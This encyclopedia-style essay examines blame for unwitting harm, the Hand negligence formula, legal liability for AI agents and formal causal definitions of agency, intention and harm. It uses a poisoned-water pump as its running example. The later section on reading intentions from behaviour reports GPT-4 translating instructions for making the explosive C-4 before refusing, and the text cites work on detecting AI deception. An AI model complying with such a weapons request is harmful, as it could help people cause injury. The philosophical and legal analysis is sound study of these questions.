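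The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) sets out the argument in detail. In outline, it runs:

1. People who do wrong in ignorance are to blame for it only if they are to blame for their ignorance.
2. People cannot simply choose what to believe, so they are to blame for their ignorance only if they are to blame for an earlier act or omission that led to it.
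3. They are to blame for that earlier act or omission only if they knew it was wrong, or are to blame for not knowing.
4. So blame for an unwitting wrong must trace back to something the person did while knowing it was wrong.
5. Many unwitting wrongs do not trace back to anything of this kind.
6. So people are not to blame for many unwitting wrongs.

If the man in variant 4 saw the notice and thought, "I ought to read that, but I can't be bothered," he knowingly did wrong and is to blame for what followed. More likely, he was thinking about something else and did not knowingly do wrong. He may have earlier skipped the safety briefing at which the owner told everyone to read notices, but if he sincerely thought the briefing was a waste of time, he did not knowingly do wrong then either. Unless we find a knowing wrong somewhere, the argument implies that he is as blameless as the man in variant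 3.

On this argument, some people who know less than they should are still to blame, but no one has to check endlessly. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, describes Ed, who wanders onto private land. Ed could have looked up the boundaries at the municipal office, but ordinary prudence doesn't require walkers to do that. If he watched for signs and still missed them, he is not to blame. Rosen applies the same reasoning to moral ignorance. He doubts that we should blame an ordinary lord in ancient Sumer for owning slaves, since it would have taken a moral genius to see that slavery was wrong.

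In a later paper, Rosen adds that we can never be confident that anyone has knowingly acted against their own judgement of what they had most reason to do, because people may persuade themselves at the last moment that they are doing the right thing. FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, considers this the weakest step. He says he often knows perfectly well, while eating a large bowl of ice cream, that he shouldn't be eating it. The guilt people feel during an act is often good evidence that they know better. This reply restores blame for many deliberate wrongs, but it doesn't justify blaming the man at the pump, who felt no guilt because he noticed nothing.

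Some philosophers accept that blame must trace back to an earlier choice but think it does so more often than the sceptics suppose. Manuel Vargas objected in 2005 that people often could not have foreseen where their earlier choices would lead. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini reply that a person needs to have foreseen only the general kind of harm. When the man skipped the briefing, he needed to foresee only that he might miss something that mattered for safety, not that the water would be poisoned. Timpe (2018), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, also argues that Vargas's problem becomes much less serious when we examine what responsibility requires people to know.

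Amaya doubts that even successful tracing explains negligence. If the man knowingly risked missing safety information, he was reckless when he skipped the briefing, and his later failure to read the notice seems to add nothing to his fault. Murray, in *The Place of the Trace*, argues that theories that base responsibility on control still need tracing, because some kinds of negligence involve no direct control over the outcome.

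### Capacities that went unused

The sceptics' conclusion depends on the assumption that blame has to start with awareness. One reply is that a weaker kind of awareness is enough. A babysitter who feeds a child something the child is allergic to, having forgotten the parents' warning, still believes in a sense that the food is dangerous, since she would say so at once if asked. This could explain why we blame her, but not why we blame the man who never read the notice.

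FitzPatrick instead blames people whose ignorance comes from vices such as laziness or arrogance, even if they don't recognise these as vices. His view would cover the man at the pump if he thinks notices don't apply to him. Neil Levy objects that it is unreasonable to expect people to correct attitudes they see nothing wrong with.

In an example from George Sher, Alessandra leaves her dog in the car on a hot day while she collects her children from school, which usually takes a few minutes. She finds the children caught up in a dispute about a punishment, spends hours sorting it out and forgets the dog, which collapses from the heat. She loves the dog, and leaving it for a few minutes was not wrong. Sher thinks she is still to blame, because she should and could have remembered.

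Sher says the failure belongs to Alessandra because it came from features that make her who she is, such as her concern for her children and her anxiety about conflict. Critics reply that a causal connection isn't enough. Her concern for her children is a good trait, so it is unclear why its role in her forgetting should count against her.

Randolph Clarke, in *Omissions* (2014), also appeals to capacities but does not adopt Sher's account of the self. He holds that a person's ignorance can be faulty, because it falls below a standard they had the capacity to meet, even if they are not to blame for it. They may still be to blame for what they do or fail to do as a result. This stops the regress at its first step, because blame for the act no longer depends on blame for the ignorance. Fernando Rudy-Hiller questions the distinction between faulty and blameworthy ignorance.

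Joseph Raz reached a similar position in "Responsibility and the Negligence Standard" (2010). He thinks people are responsible for what results from their powers of rational agency, even when those powers fail, as long as they are acting within their "domain of secure competence", meaning the things they can normally rely on themselves to do. An adult who denied responsibility every time they dropped a glass or missed a sign would in effect be denying that they had this competence.

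Amaya's work on slips shows what an unused capacity might look like. *Out of Habit* describes a slip as acting with an intention but inadvertently doing something else, such as writing last year's date on a cheque in January. Habit is a common source of slips, though not the only one. In another of Amaya's examples, Randy plans to buy groceries for his wife's party on the way home, but becomes absorbed in thoughts about work and drives past the shop. He may not have cared enough about the party, but he may also have cared as much as anyone would, in which case his failure reveals nothing bad about his priorities.

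Amaya calls slips performance mistakes, because the person has the knowledge and ability to act well but fails to use them. A reminder is enough to correct a slip, so the man who pumps from habit needs only to be reminded of his promise. Someone who never knew the relevant fact needs new information, as the man in variant 4 does unless he read the notice yesterday and forgot it. Amaya thinks capacities explain blame well for performance mistakes but less well where ignorance has damaged a person's competence to see what they should do. He therefore doubts that a single account will cover all negligence.

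In variant 4, the man did not know about the poison, but he was still able to find out. He could read, the notice was in plain view and nothing urgent was distracting him. The capacity view can therefore explain why he is at fault and the man in variant 3 is not.

It is harder to say in general when someone has a capacity they are not using. For Sher, Alessandra could have remembered the dog if she would have done so in an appropriate range of other situations. But the answer depends on which situations count, since she might nearly always forget during school crises but would nearly always remember on ordinary afternoons. Clarke appeals instead to how people have performed in the past, but someone may have forgotten things because they didn't care about them, or may since have lost the ability.

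Levy adds that people don't decide when to remember or notice something, and that we can't reasonably expect a capacity to operate on a given occasion if whether it does is a matter of chance. Samuel Murray replies that people have a capacity for vigilance that gives them direct control over how aware they are. *Blameworthiness, slips, and the obvious need to pay enough attention* (2023) defends the view that people are directly to blame only if they are aware of what makes their conduct wrong.

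People's ordinary judgements fit the capacity view. In a 2019 study, Murray and colleagues found that people held others responsible for forgetting mainly when they had an adequate opportunity to remember, however much the person who forgot cared. This counts against one sceptical explanation, that we blame forgetful people because we mistake forgetting for not caring. It does not show that the blame is fair, because a sceptic can accept the findings and conclude that people blame one another too much.

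### Is an omission an action?

The man in variant 4 pumps, but it is less clear that failing to read the notice is also something he does. Jennifer Hornsby, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), describes Jane, who intentionally does not answer a question. There is no event that is Jane's not answering, so if actions are events, her intentional omission isn't an action.

Variant 4 doesn't depend on this point. The man fills the cistern intentionally, so by Davidson's formula he poisons the household, though unintentionally. The same is true of the man in variant 3. The missed notice affects whether the man took the care he owed, but not whether the poisoning was something he did.

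The waterworks case is harder if water runs down to the house without a pump and an attendant has to close a valve when a warning lamp lights. He falls asleep, the lamp lights, and the poison reaches the household. Like Anscombe's night watchman, he may be doing nothing intentional under any description. If so, under Davidson's formula he is not the agent of the poisoning.

Treating agency as causing change does not obviously help. The household would have lived if the attendant had closed the valve, but also if a passing postman had closed it. If failing to prevent the deaths is enough to cause them, the postman caused them too. The attendant differs from the postman because closing the valve was his job. An omission therefore seems to be the absence of an action that some duty or expectation called for. Similarly, the Model Penal Code generally punishes omissions only when the law imposes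 a duty to act.

If this is right, a person can be answerable for a harm without having done anything to bring it about. The attendant must still be an agent, a being that can act, or it would make no sense to say he should have closed the valve. Not all omissions are negligent. If he had seen the lamp and left the valve open because he wanted the household dead, he would have intended their deaths even though he did nothing.

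### The Hand formula

Saying that people must take reasonable care does not tell them how much care that is. Judge Learned Hand proposed a way to work it out in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. He compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if:

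> B < P × L

Suppose the owner of the pump could install a $200 sensor that stops it when the water contains poison. Without the sensor, there is a 0.1% chance of a poisoning that would cause a loss of $1,000,000:

> P × L = 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $1,000

The sensor costs $200 and removes an expected loss of $1,000, so leaving it out is negligent. It would still be negligent at any chance of poisoning above 0.02%, the point at which the expected loss equals the $200 price of the sensor.

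This assumes that the sensor always works. If it detects only half of all poisonings, it removes $500 of expected loss and is still worth buying, but it isn't worth buying if it detects fewer than one in five. The cost and the probability must also cover the same period. If the chance is 0.1% a year and the sensor lasts ten years, the $200 sensor removes an expected loss of about $10,000.

The formula also distinguishes between the two men who don't know about the poison. Reading a notice takes a few seconds, so failing to read it is negligent even if the risk is small. The man in variant 3 could have discovered the poison only by testing the water. If a test costs $50 and the chance of poison when there is no warning sign is one in a million, the expected loss is $1, so he isn't negligent for pumping without a test.

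None of the three quantities is a state of mind. An owner who has never thought about poison and an owner who worries about it every night are equally negligent if neither buys the sensor, though the worried one may be reckless as well. The probability depends on what a reasonable person in the owner's position would have known, whether or not the owner knew it. Conduct can therefore be negligent under the formula regardless of what the person intended, believed or noticed.

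This has drawbacks as an account of moral blame. Amaya reports objections that it is unclear who the reasonable person is, and why someone who is merely bad at estimating risks should deserve blame. In hindsight, people also tend to overestimate how likely an event was, so a jury that has heard about the deaths may put the chance of poisoning well above 0.1%.

The formula also doesn't account for who pays for the precaution and who bears the risk. If the sensor cost $1,500, the owner could leave it out without being negligent, saving the money while the household faced the danger. Under strict liability, the owner would pay for the deaths whether or not leaving it out was careless, so a court wouldn't need to decide that question. The owner would still have a reason to buy a $200 sensor, since it would save an expected $1,000 in damages.

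### Risky agents without intentions

A standard that does not require a state of mind appeals to lawyers dealing with machines that may not have one. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, point out that many laws make liability depend on intention. If AI programs have no intentions, people might escape liability by having a program do what they would otherwise do themselves.

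Ayres and Balkin propose two remedies, both already common in law. Courts can presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or they can ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin would require reasonable care from those people where the law would otherwise require proof that a human acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness. If humans already face a stricter standard, as trustees do, the same standard would apply when they use AI.

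Ayres and Balkin justify this by arguing that the law often makes liability depend on what a person actually had in mind to protect human freedom. For example, people might be afraid to criticise politicians if every honest mistake could lead to a lawsuit. Ayres and Balkin argue that current AI programs have no such freedom to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. A critic could answer that the people who build and use these programs can still be frightened into silence. Ayres and Balkin address a related point, readers' interest in receiving information, but think it does not justify a weaker standard for AI.

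A language model can invent crimes and attribute them to a real person. Some writers think courts should compare such a model to a defective product rather than a careless journalist, because it doesn't investigate a story before producing text. The developer should take reasonable care in choosing training data, filtering outputs and testing the system, and users should check the model's output before publishing it.

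Ayres and Balkin also say that people should not owe less care because they use an AI agent instead of a human one. This can conflict with the comparison to a defective product. Suppose the owner of the pump replaces an attendant with the automatic controller from variant 6, and someone then nails up a notice about the poison. A human attendant would have been negligent not to read it, and the owner would normally have been liable for an employee's negligence. The controller can't read. If we judge its design by the Hand formula, the owner is negligent only if a sensor or some other way of getting the warning to the controller was worth its cost. If we ask what a careful attendant would have done, the owner is liable even if no such device was worth buying. Measuring the machine against a human gives the household more protection, but it makes owners liable even when they took every reasonable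 precaution.

### Attributing the conduct to people

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (May 2026), accuse Ayres and Balkin of "metaphysical denial", by which they mean inferring that because AI has no mental states, it can't have intentions and responsibility must always lead back to a human. Gervais and Nay argue that intent in law has never been only a matter of what someone was thinking. Courts hold people to contracts they say they signed as a joke, and convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing employees' knowledge to them. A court can therefore treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the people or firms the system acts for.

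The accusation overstates the difference between the two proposals. Ayres and Balkin also want courts to attribute intentions to AI programs where necessary, and Gervais and Nay also hold humans responsible. The main difference is that Gervais and Nay think the system's own behaviour can be evidence for treating its conduct as intentional.

In one experiment, researchers asked an AI agent to build a working web service and put obstacles in its way, including missing software, permission errors and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent never switched to a different goal, and it almost always tried a new approach instead of repeating a failed command. Courts treat this kind of persistence in humans as evidence of purpose, but it is evidence of a purpose to do the task, not to cause the harm that comes with it. For example, a controller that keeps finding ways around blocked pipes to fill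 a cistern with poisoned water is evidently directed at filling the cistern, but its persistence doesn't show whether it is also directed at poisoning anyone.

A court also needs someone to whom it can attribute the conduct. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that sometimes there is no such person. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have had legal personality, but always with human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no identifiable human in that position. She does not think legal personhood for AI would solve this, because the problem is enforcement.

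*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) describes how designers, data scientists, manufacturers, operators and regulators can all influence what an AI system does, which makes it hard to trace responsibility fairly to any one of them. Each may have taken reasonable care over their own part. Holding the firm that deploys the system strictly liable would at least give victims someone to claim against, but it would not show that the firm had done anything wrong.

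*Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) traces responsibility for these harms to the people who decided to delegate a task to the system. They are to blame if the purpose of delegating did not justify the risk. Tracing seems to work better here than for the man who missed the notice, because deploying an autonomous system is usually a deliberate decision, and those who make it often know that the system may do things they can't predict. Tracing works less well for users who do not realise how much they have delegated.

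Another approach is to set standards for the system's own conduct. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents to obey human laws, because such agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a human did them. A controller built this way might refuse to pump water if it had evidence that the water was poisoned.

Such a controller could fall short of its standard, as a faulty brake can, but that wouldn't necessarily make it careless. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can cause harm and have tasks, but can't have duties. They argue that it has no moral duties because it cannot choose to act otherwise, and no legal duties because no legal system treats it as a legal person. Negligence is the breach of a duty of care, so if they are right, a controller that pumps poison has failed at its task without being negligent.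 The question is then whether whoever could have bought the $200 sensor took enough care.

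## Formal models of intention, agency and harm

Even if the automatic controller in variant 6 cannot be negligent, it might be an agent, intend something or harm someone. Computer scientists have given agency, intention and harm separate definitions that are precise enough to calculate with. Applying all three requires only a small model of the pump.

### A causal model of the pump

A structural causal model represents a situation as a set of variables, with equations that determine each variable's value from the others it depends on. Judea Pearl laid the foundations for the modern use of these models.

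Let *D* be 1 if the controller pumps and 0 if it stays off. Likewise, *W* is 1 if water reaches the cistern, *P* is 1 if poison reaches the house, and *I* is 1 if the household falls ill. The background condition *C* is 1 if the source contains poison.

> W = D
>
> P = D × C
>
> I = P

Suppose the controller chooses whatever earns the higher score, and its engineers give it 10 points for delivering water and take off 1 point for the energy that pumping uses:

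> S = 10W − D

The source contains poison, so *C* is 1. Pumping results in water, poison and illness, for a score of 10 − 1 = 9. Staying off scores 0, so the controller pumps.

The equations run in one direction only. To work out what an intervention would do, we replace one variable's equation with a fixed value and leave the others unchanged. If a bad oyster makes the household ill, *I* becomes 1, but the pump does not start. If a tanker fills the cistern with clean water, *W* is 1 whatever the controller does, while *P* still depends on whether the controller pumps.

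### Would the controller act differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe very effectively, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

Suppose someone connects the pipe backwards, so that pumping empties a full cistern and staying off leaves it full. Pumping now scores −1 and staying off scores 10. A controller that learns of the change and recalculates will stay off, so it is an agent. If the pipe leaks instead, so that pumping delivers water with probability *p*, the expected score for pumping is 10*p* − 1. The controller will pump only if *p* is above 0.1.

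The simple controller with a float fails this test. When the pipe is backwards, it still runs the motor whenever the float is low, which keeps the float low. Kenton and colleagues say the same of a thermostat attached to a heater that someone has altered to cool the room. But they add that the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning (by trial, error and reward) in the same way, because the training process adapts but the policy it produces is usually frozen afterwards.

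This definition excludes the flood without requiring an agent to be alive or conscious. It may also exclude some organisms that other philosophers count as minimal agents. If a bacterium's swimming mechanism started working in reverse, the bacterium would probably swim away from its food, and only natural selection would correct the mistake. Counting the process that created a system as part of the agent would let the bacterium qualify, but then the agent would no longer be just the bacterium, or just the system in the pump house.

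The definition can also be used to find out what an agent is trying to achieve. In an example from the paper, a mouse stands in the middle of three icy squares. It has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chooses, and the cheese has a 0.9 probability of being on the right. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it goes left. If experimenters usually put the cheese on the left, a mouse that has learned this will go left. If they make its chance of getting the cheese independent of where it ends up, it will stop adapting to changes in the ice. The mouse therefore cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese.

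The recalculating controller adapts to changes in how pumping affects the water supply, but not to changes in how the poison affects people. If the household took an antidote, the controller would pump exactly as before.

### What the controller intends

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose that an agent intends an outcome of its action if some alternative action would have been at least as good for the agent, had that outcome been guaranteed under the alternative. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, because he would have no reason to start the fire if the money were coming anyway, but would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

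More exactly, let *Y* be a set of outcomes of the policy the agent follows. The agent intends the outcomes in *Y* if there is an alternative policy for which:

> expected utility of the actual policy ≤ expected utility of the alternative, with the outcomes in Y held as the actual policy makes them

*Y* must also be minimal, meaning no smaller set of outcomes would satisfy the condition. The full definition applies the same requirement to the circumstances in which the outcomes are held fixed.

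The controller's utility is its score, its actual policy earns 9, and its alternative is to stay off.

| Outcome guaranteed while the controller stays off | Score | At least 9? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No |
| Water | 10 | Yes |
| Poison | 0 | No |
| Illness | 0 | No |
| Water and illness | 10 | Yes, but water alone is enough |

The controller therefore intends to deliver the water but does not intend the poisoning or the illness. Without the minimality requirement, the illness would count as intended under the last row merely because it appears alongside the water. The definition allows sets of outcomes because one reason may not be enough. Someone might give to charity to help people, impress friends and reduce a tax bill, but would keep the money if any of these benefits were missing. This donor intends all three benefits but does not intend to get the charity's newsletter.

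The results change if a murderer rewrites the score to give 10 points for illness and none for water. Staying off would then be worth 10 if either the poison or the illness were guaranteed, so the controller intends the illness as its end and the poisoning as its means. These results match Bratman's informal tests for the two bombers.

An agent can also take a harm into account without intending it. Suppose the engineers restore the original score but deduct 5 points if the household falls ill. Pumping now scores 4, which still beats 0, so the controller pumps. If the illness were guaranteed either way, staying off would score −5 and the controller would still pump, so it does not intend the illness. The engineers therefore can't prevent the illness by removing an intention to cause it. Staying off would become the better choice only if the deduction were more than 9 points.

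Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision, through that outcome, to its utility. In the original model, no path runs from the illness to the score, so the illness cannot be intended, whatever numbers the model uses. The path must exist in the agent's own model of the world. Chisholm's nephew runs over a pedestrian without knowing that the man is his uncle. He does not intend to kill his uncle by doing so, because in his model the pedestrian is someone else.

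*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives an earlier definition of intention. Roughly, someone intends an outcome if they would not have acted had the action made no difference to it. Ward and colleagues build on this idea but object to the detailed version, which counts only the best outcomes an agent could get. They imagine a video recommender that earns a point whenever a user keeps watching, and does best when the user falls asleep with the app on. Under the earlier definition, the recommender intends the user to fall asleep with the app on, which it can't influence, but does not intend to keep people watching with addictive videos.

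### Harm and the second pump

The controller's score does not measure how the household fares, so harm requires a different measure. Suppose the household's utility is 1 if its members are well and 0 if they are ill. On the simplest definition of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, pumping harms them because their utility is 0 if the controller pumps and would have been 1 if it had stayed off.

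Agency, intention and harm can vary independently, as the table shows.

| Case | Agent? | Illness intended? | Harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood carrying poison | No | No | Yes |
| Float controller, poisoned source | No | No | Yes |
| Recalculating controller, clean source | Yes | No | No |
| Recalculating controller, poisoned source | Yes | No | Yes |
| Same controller, rewarded for illness | Yes | Yes | Yes |

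The simplest definition fails when something else would have caused the same harm. Suppose a neighbour's pump draws on the same source and starts whenever the controller stays off. The controller's model leaves out this second pump, so the controller pumps as before. If the model included it, the controller would stay off to save energy. The neighbour's pump would have poisoned the household if the controller had stayed off, so on the simplest definition the controller does not harm them. A murderer could use the same reasoning to deny harming a victim whom an accomplice was waiting to kill.

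Philosophers call this pre-emption. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, point out that it has long troubled theories of causation, and they borrow the solution. Their definition has two main conditions:

1. The victim's actual utility is below a default level.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

We test for causation by switching to the alternative action while holding chosen variables at their actual values. The neighbour's pump was off, so we hold it off. If we also switch off the controller, no poison arrives and the household stays well, so pumping caused the illness. If the default is good health, pumping also harmed the household.

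The default deals with the problem of Batman's golf clubs, because if Robin's default is to have none, he has not fallen below it. Beckers and colleagues give the similar example of a waiter who gets no tip. This may be a harm in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in much of Europe. They offer no general method for setting the default, and they regard disagreements about it as real disagreements about harm.

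An action can also cause a harm while preventing a worse one. In another of their examples, a self-driving car is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary car, and its driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a fence and injures him. If we hold fixed that the car never hit the stationary car, Bob would have been unhurt had it not steered into the fence, so steering caused his injury and harmed him. But it did not "strictly" harm him, because doing nothing would have left him worse off. Bob replies that he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. If he is right, and the model includes an alert as a third option, the car did strictly harm him.

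### Default actions and default outcomes

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened with what would have happened under a default *action*. Their measure is the expected loss:

> harm = expected value of max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)

They illustrate it with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills 20%, so again 80% survive. Compared with no treatment, the first harms nobody. The second has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have lived without it. An algorithm that uses only survival rates can't distinguish the treatments.

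Richens and colleagues propose subtracting λ times the expected harm from the utility an agent maximises. We could adapt this to the controller by giving pumping an expected score of 9 − λ*c*, where *c* is the chance of poison. With λ set at 9,000, the controller would stay off whenever it put that chance above 0.1%.

A default action also helps to judge omissions. The sleeping attendant's default is to close the valve, so he harms the household by leaving it open, whereas the passing postman does no harm because his default is to walk on. A default level of health does not distinguish the two cases, because the household falls equally far below it in both. But the default actions differ only because we have already decided that closing the valve was the attendant's job.

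Beckers and colleagues object that the measure is always zero when an agent takes the default action. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, then by this measure the doctor has not harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues answer that we should compare the treatment with no treatment. Similarly, we should compare the controller's pumping with staying off, even if it normally pumps.

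To handle pre-emption, Richens and colleagues measure harm along selected causal paths. Ignoring the path by which the first pump keeps the second one off gives the same answer as holding the second pump off. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing paths gives the modeller too much freedom to get the result they want. The reply is that no single formula could work, because cases with the same equations seem to differ in whether someone is harmed. For example, a thief who takes one dollar from Bob, and so prevents another thief from taking two, seems to harm him, but someone who shoots Bob to spare him death by torture arguably does not.

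The rival definition also has a counterexample. A soldier is drowning, and his officer does not try to save him. One enemy sharpshooter would have fired if the officer had tried, and another fires because the officer does not. The soldier dies either way. But if we imagine a rescue while holding fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, the soldier lives, so the officer's inaction counts as harming him. Formally, this is the same step that gave the right answer about the second pump. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern therefore need a reason to allow it in one case and not in the other, and their definition does not supply one.

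### Degrees of blame

An outcome can be harmful without anyone deserving blame for it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blameworthiness by what the agent believed before acting. Let δ be the amount by which the action raised the probability of the bad outcome compared with an alternative, or 0 if it did not raise it. Then:

> degree of blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost of the alternative) ÷ N

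If the alternative would have cost less than the action, the extra cost is 0. *N* is larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less the extra cost reduces the agent's blameworthiness. If there are several alternatives, the degree of blameworthiness is the highest result that any of them gives. Someone who could have saved a stranger only by dying may therefore have a degree of blameworthiness close to zero.

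Suppose a man thinks there is a 30% chance that the water is poisoned, and his only alternative is to carry clean water from a well, at a cost of 20. If *N* is 100, his degree of blameworthiness for the poisoning is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. If *N* is 25, it is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. We have to choose *N* ourselves, by judging how far the cost of the alternative excuses him.

The man in variant 3 has no idea that the water is poisoned, so δ is 0 and he is blameless. The man in variant 4, who ignored the notice, is also blameless if we judge him by his own beliefs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that the agent's beliefs are reasonable. To blame him, we would have to use the probability he would have assigned if he had read the notice, which brings back negligence law's standard of care.

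Pre-emption is a problem here too. Suppose the man who pumps in order to kill knows that a second pump would otherwise poison the household. He is certain they will fall ill whatever he does, so δ is 0, and the formula makes him blameless for their illness. We can fix this by describing the outcome more narrowly, as illness from water that *his* pump delivered. He is then fully blameworthy, but only because we chose the description that gives this answer.

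### Reading intentions from behaviour

The controller's engineers wrote down its score, but nobody writes down the utility function that a trained system ends up with, if it has one. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version of their definition. Under this version, a system intended an outcome if it changes its policy when observers guarantee that outcome. They prove that this agrees with the original definition if the system always adopts the best policy for its utility function, whatever the intervention, and changes policy only when it strictly gains by doing so.

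They apply the test to CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin. Other researchers had trained a system on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the coin was put directly in front of the system, it kept running to the end of the level, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin. A system trained with coins in many places did change course.

The results for OpenAI's language model GPT-4 are harder to interpret. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This change suggests that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help. GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face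 value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. A more natural explanation is that naming the explosive alerted GPT-4 to what the text was about. The added sentence was meant to guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4, but it also changed the information GPT-4 had.

It is also hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a system has adopted a new policy or is applying an old one to new information. If someone fills the cistern by hand, the float controller stops pumping, which looks like evidence that it intended to fill the cistern. But it is still following the same rule, "pump when the float is low", with a different input. Ward and colleagues treat the way GPT-4 adapts to its prompt as a change of policy. Someone who holds that a frozen policy is not an agent could instead say that GPT-4 applies a single, very complicated rule throughout.

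More recent work treats agency and intention as matters of degree rather than yes-or-no questions. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) introduces numerical measures of agency and an "intention quotient" for systems that make decisions under uncertainty. Cano Córdoba uses them to examine a system's past behavior and help determine responsibility for unintended harm it caused.

### What the answers depend on

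All these results depend on which variables the modeller includes. If we replace "water delivered" and "poison delivered" with a single variable, "poisoned water delivered", and give the 10 points for that, then guaranteeing poisoned water makes staying off worth 10. The controller now intends to deliver poisoned water, although the pump is unchanged. This is the closeness problem from the debate over double effect, and the mathematics does not solve it. Similarly, if we leave the neighbour's pump out of the equations and record only that the household would have fallen ill anyway, there is no variable to hold fixed, so the illness no longer counts as harm.

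Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the variables chosen for the model. If the model omits an agent's real goal, their procedure may label one of that goal's causes as the goal. They also assume that separate agents have separate utilities. When a human and a robot share a utility, the procedure treats them as a single agent, so it could not distinguish the controller from an owner who wanted exactly what the controller was built to maximise.

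A reader commenting on the online summary, also called *Discovering Agents*, raises a more basic objection. The method requires experimenters to change the mechanisms that connect variables. If they can't intervene on a mechanism, and can only infer it from the events it is supposed to explain, it may exist only in the modeller's imagination. This is a minor problem for the pump, because an experimenter can reverse the pipe. It is more serious for a system that acts through people's opinions, because nobody can reset how a population reacts to what it reads to see whether the system adapts.

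## Whether artificial systems are agents, and of what kind

Computer scientists now use the word "agent" mostly for AI systems that act through other software. Typically, a language model produces text and a program carries out some of it as commands, so the system can edit files, send messages or spend money. Such a system can cause much more varied harm than a pump controller, and nobody has written a score that covers everything it is meant to achieve. Philosophers dispute whether it is an agent in any philosophical sense, partly because they disagree about what it takes to have a belief or a goal.

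### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett describes the intentional stance as a way of predicting something's behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. A chess player who expects a computer to protect its queen takes this stance and doesn't need to know how the program works. If she took the physical stance instead, she would have to work out the next move from the state of the computer's circuits. Dennett held that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is an intentional system, whatever it has inside.

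Dennett argued that a system's internal makeup doesn't matter to whether it has beliefs. He pointed out that a human being consists of about a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism. If mindless parts ruled out beliefs, people would have none. This removes one objection to AI agents, but it gives no reason to think that any particular AI system has beliefs.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, develops Dennett's approach into three conditions and calls anything that meets all of them free. The system must pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires, it must have more than one course of action open to it, and its beliefs and desires must make the difference to what it does. List does not claim that any current AI system meets these conditions, but he denies that a system fails them merely because its algorithm is deterministic or its behaviour predictable.

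An obvious objection is that behaving *as if* one had beliefs isn't the same as having them. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) recounts an older version of this objection, made by Manuel Velasquez about corporations. Velasquez thought that only conscious minds literally have intentions, so a corporation has them only in an as-if sense.

List agrees that Dennett makes agency seem to depend too much on the observer. List's own test is whether we have good explanatory reasons to regard a system as an agent. He argues that firms and states really are agents because social scientists could not make sense of their behaviour without treating them as agents. A thermostat presumably fails this stricter test. We can predict its behaviour by saying that it wants the room warm, but a wiring diagram explains that behaviour just as well.

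The stance is harder to apply to a language model than to a dog. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that we can usually guess an animal's drives, such as feeding or fleeing, and then infer its beliefs from what it does. If a hungry dog goes for the food only when the kitchen is empty, it probably believes that someone would stop it. Nobody knows which drives, if any, to attribute to a language model, so many combinations of belief and desire will fit the same behaviour. A chatbot also does nothing but produce text, so if it contradicts itself, we have no other behaviour to show which statement it believes. This is less of a problem for a system that runs commands, since we can compare what it writes with what it does.

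### Do language models have beliefs and desires?

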